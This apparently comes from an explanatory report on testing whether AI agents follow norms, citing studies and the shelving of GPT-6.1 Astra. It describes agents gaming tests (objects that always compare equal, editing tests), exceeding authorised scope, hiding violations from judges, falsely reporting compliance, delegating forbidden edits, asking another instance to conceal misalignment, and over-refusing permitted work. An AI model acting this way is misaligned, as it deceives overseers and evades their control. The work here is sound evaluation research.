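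Prompts can have even larger effects. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 coding tasks with contradictory tests and forbade it to change the tests. It cheated in more than 85% of tasks when the instructions were loose, but in only 1% when they told it to stop and explain any flawed tests. Because the strict prompt also told the agent what to do instead of cheating, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

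In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 40 professional scenarios with performance targets that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. Each scenario had one version that required the model to reach the target and another that only described the benefit of reaching it. Of 473 pairs of runs, 50 had a violation only in the first version and 30 only in the second, so testing just one version would have missed some violations.

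Two of the scenarios involved almost the same work, checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and writing a report. Models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that the setting caused the gap. But it shows that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to a very similar one.

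For the coding agent, the designer could put the norm in the user's request, a project guide or a comment in the test file. The forbidden act could be described as "editing", "updating" or "simplifying" a test. If violations rise when one of these details changes, the agent has probably tied the norm to a particular cue. Tennant and colleagues found a similar problem when they swapped the meanings of words and their models kept choosing the same ones.

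A small test can reveal a bad habit, but showing that a grave violation is rare enough to accept also takes many different scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in Li and colleagues' 80 runs, but those covered only 40 scenarios, so the 95% confidence interval for its violation rate across scenarios extended to 8.8%. By the same calculation, ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,700 different scenarios without a violation.

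### New acts of the same kind

An agent can also obey all the rules it was trained on and still violate their purpose. The designer can test for this by leaving some forbidden acts out of training and making them possible in the evaluation. If training penalised deleting checks from test files, the evaluation could let the agent write code that recognises the test inputs. An agent that avoids both has learned something broader than a list of banned commands, while one that switches to the new method has only learned to avoid the penalty.

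Zhong and colleagues found several such methods. Some agents created objects that compared as equal to whatever the test expected. Others counted how often the test called a function and returned a different answer each time. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, used various methods, while Claude models mostly changed the tests. Making the tests read-only was therefore particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, but it didn't stop other forms of cheating.

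Substitution can make a judge far less effective than its average accuracy suggests. In the calculation above, the judge misses half of all edits at random, so a high enough weight still deters editing. Suppose instead that it catches every obvious edit and misses every disguised one. Its measured catch rate is still 50% if the training examples contain equal numbers of each, but an agent that switches to disguised edits earns 10 with no penalty, however large *w* is. The designer should therefore report the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of violation.

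A second set of tests, hidden from the agent, helps the designer find substitutes that nobody anticipated. If the agent's code passes 95% of the visible tests but only 60% of the hidden ones, the agent may have fitted its code to the visible tests. This comparison can't reveal unauthorised access or a lie, so the designer still needs to inspect what the agent did.

A norm can also forbid anything not explicitly allowed. The UK's AI Security Institute used such a rule when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, the model attacked targets that were not allowed. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A broadly worded rule therefore needs testing as much as a list does.

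### Testing without the judge

An agent may behave well only because the judge is present. For example, Neufeld's Pac-Man agent that trained without penalties hadn't learned the norm against eating ghosts, and avoided eating them only while the supervisor blocked forbidden moves.

To test for this, the designer can run the same tasks with and without the judge. In the second version, nothing blocks or penalises the agent, and the instructions don't mention monitoring. A separate program checks both versions from logs that the agent can't change. The results can differ in several ways:

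- If violations are equally rare in both versions, the agent's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the judge.
- If they rise when the judge is absent, the agent has learned to rely on it or to avoid getting caught.
- If the logs show violations that the judge misses in both versions, the agent may have learned the judge's blind spots.

Training against a monitor can teach an agent to conceal its violations instead of avoiding them.

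The agent's own report can't replace the independent check. Lee and colleagues examined 178 violations that occurred only under added pressure. In 60 of them, the agent falsely wrote in its final report that it had complied.

The agent may still believe it is being watched after the judge is removed. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. A violation in an artificial test shows that the agent can break the norm under those conditions, but good behaviour may depend on the agent recognising the test. Realistic tasks reduce this problem, and monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests miss.

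### Four failures and their signs

The tests should also help the designer work out what went wrong. Four failures are especially important for an agent with an act signal.

| Failure | Coding example | Sign in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting an unlisted act | Writing code that recognises the test inputs | Visible tests pass much more often than hidden ones |
| Harmful omission | Finding a security hole and saying nothing | Few forbidden acts, but missing warnings or reports |
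| Delegating the act | Asking another agent to edit the tests | Test files change although the agent's own commands look clean |
| Refusing permitted work | Declining to change a test at the user's request | Low completion even when no norm stands in the way |

A test, like an act signal, can miss omissions. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents had instructions to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. The program recorded a violation if the agent changed anything before asking, but it didn't check whether the agent asked, so an agent that did nothing would pass. To test a norm that requires action, the designer has to create situations where the norm applies and count how often the agent follows it.

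If an act signal counts only the coding agent's own actions, the agent can avoid the penalty by asking another agent to make the edit. METR describes a related incident, shared by OpenAI, in which a model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. In Lee and colleagues' tests, one model needed approval from a "code owner", someone with authority over the code being changed. It used an emergency option to give that role to a reviewer who had already approved the change.

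To test whether the agent delegates forbidden changes, the designer can give it access to a second agent or a scheduler and trace each such change back to the instruction that started it. The norm should cover requesting or arranging a violation, and the act signal should penalise that request. The agent should still be free to ask the person in charge of the tests for permission.

Refusals can make an agent look safer than it is. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for agents that control robots, notes that an agent can get a high safety rate just by rejecting tasks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of the trials where at least one applied. Most failures in those trials came from incomplete work rather than violations.

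Lee and colleagues included control versions of their scenarios with no rule against the action that would complete the task. In these, the model gpt-oss-20b often failed to act even though it was allowed to, so some of its apparent compliance with the rule was just failure to do the task.

However, stopping is the right response to some tasks. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to flag an impossible task for a person and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. The designer should count stops separately for possible and impossible tasks. An agent that never stops on impossible tasks may be cheating, but stopping is no use if the agent does it on every possible task too.

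### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope or on how it told users about the work it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used external tools when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early.

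This case shows why a developer needs separate results for success and scope. GPT-6.1 Astra improved on success but got worse on scope, and OpenAI treated the worse scope result as sufficient reason not to release it. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that pressure to finish increases violations, although they applied that pressure through instructions rather than training.

But the reports don't describe the rewards that OpenAI used, or say whether they included a separate act signal. The behaviour could result from too small a penalty for exceeding authorisation, a judge that missed such violations, or too large a reward for persistence. It could also have a cause outside the reward, such as the training examples. OpenAI was still planning to investigate why the model had got worse.

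The case is also not evidence that a particular method of combining the signals fails. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that a different model was responsible for the 20 September incident, in which an agent got around restrictions on internet access, so that incident can't supply the missing details. To find out whether the reward was the cause, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model that differ only in their act signals, then compare how often each completes its tasks and how often it exceeds its authorisation.
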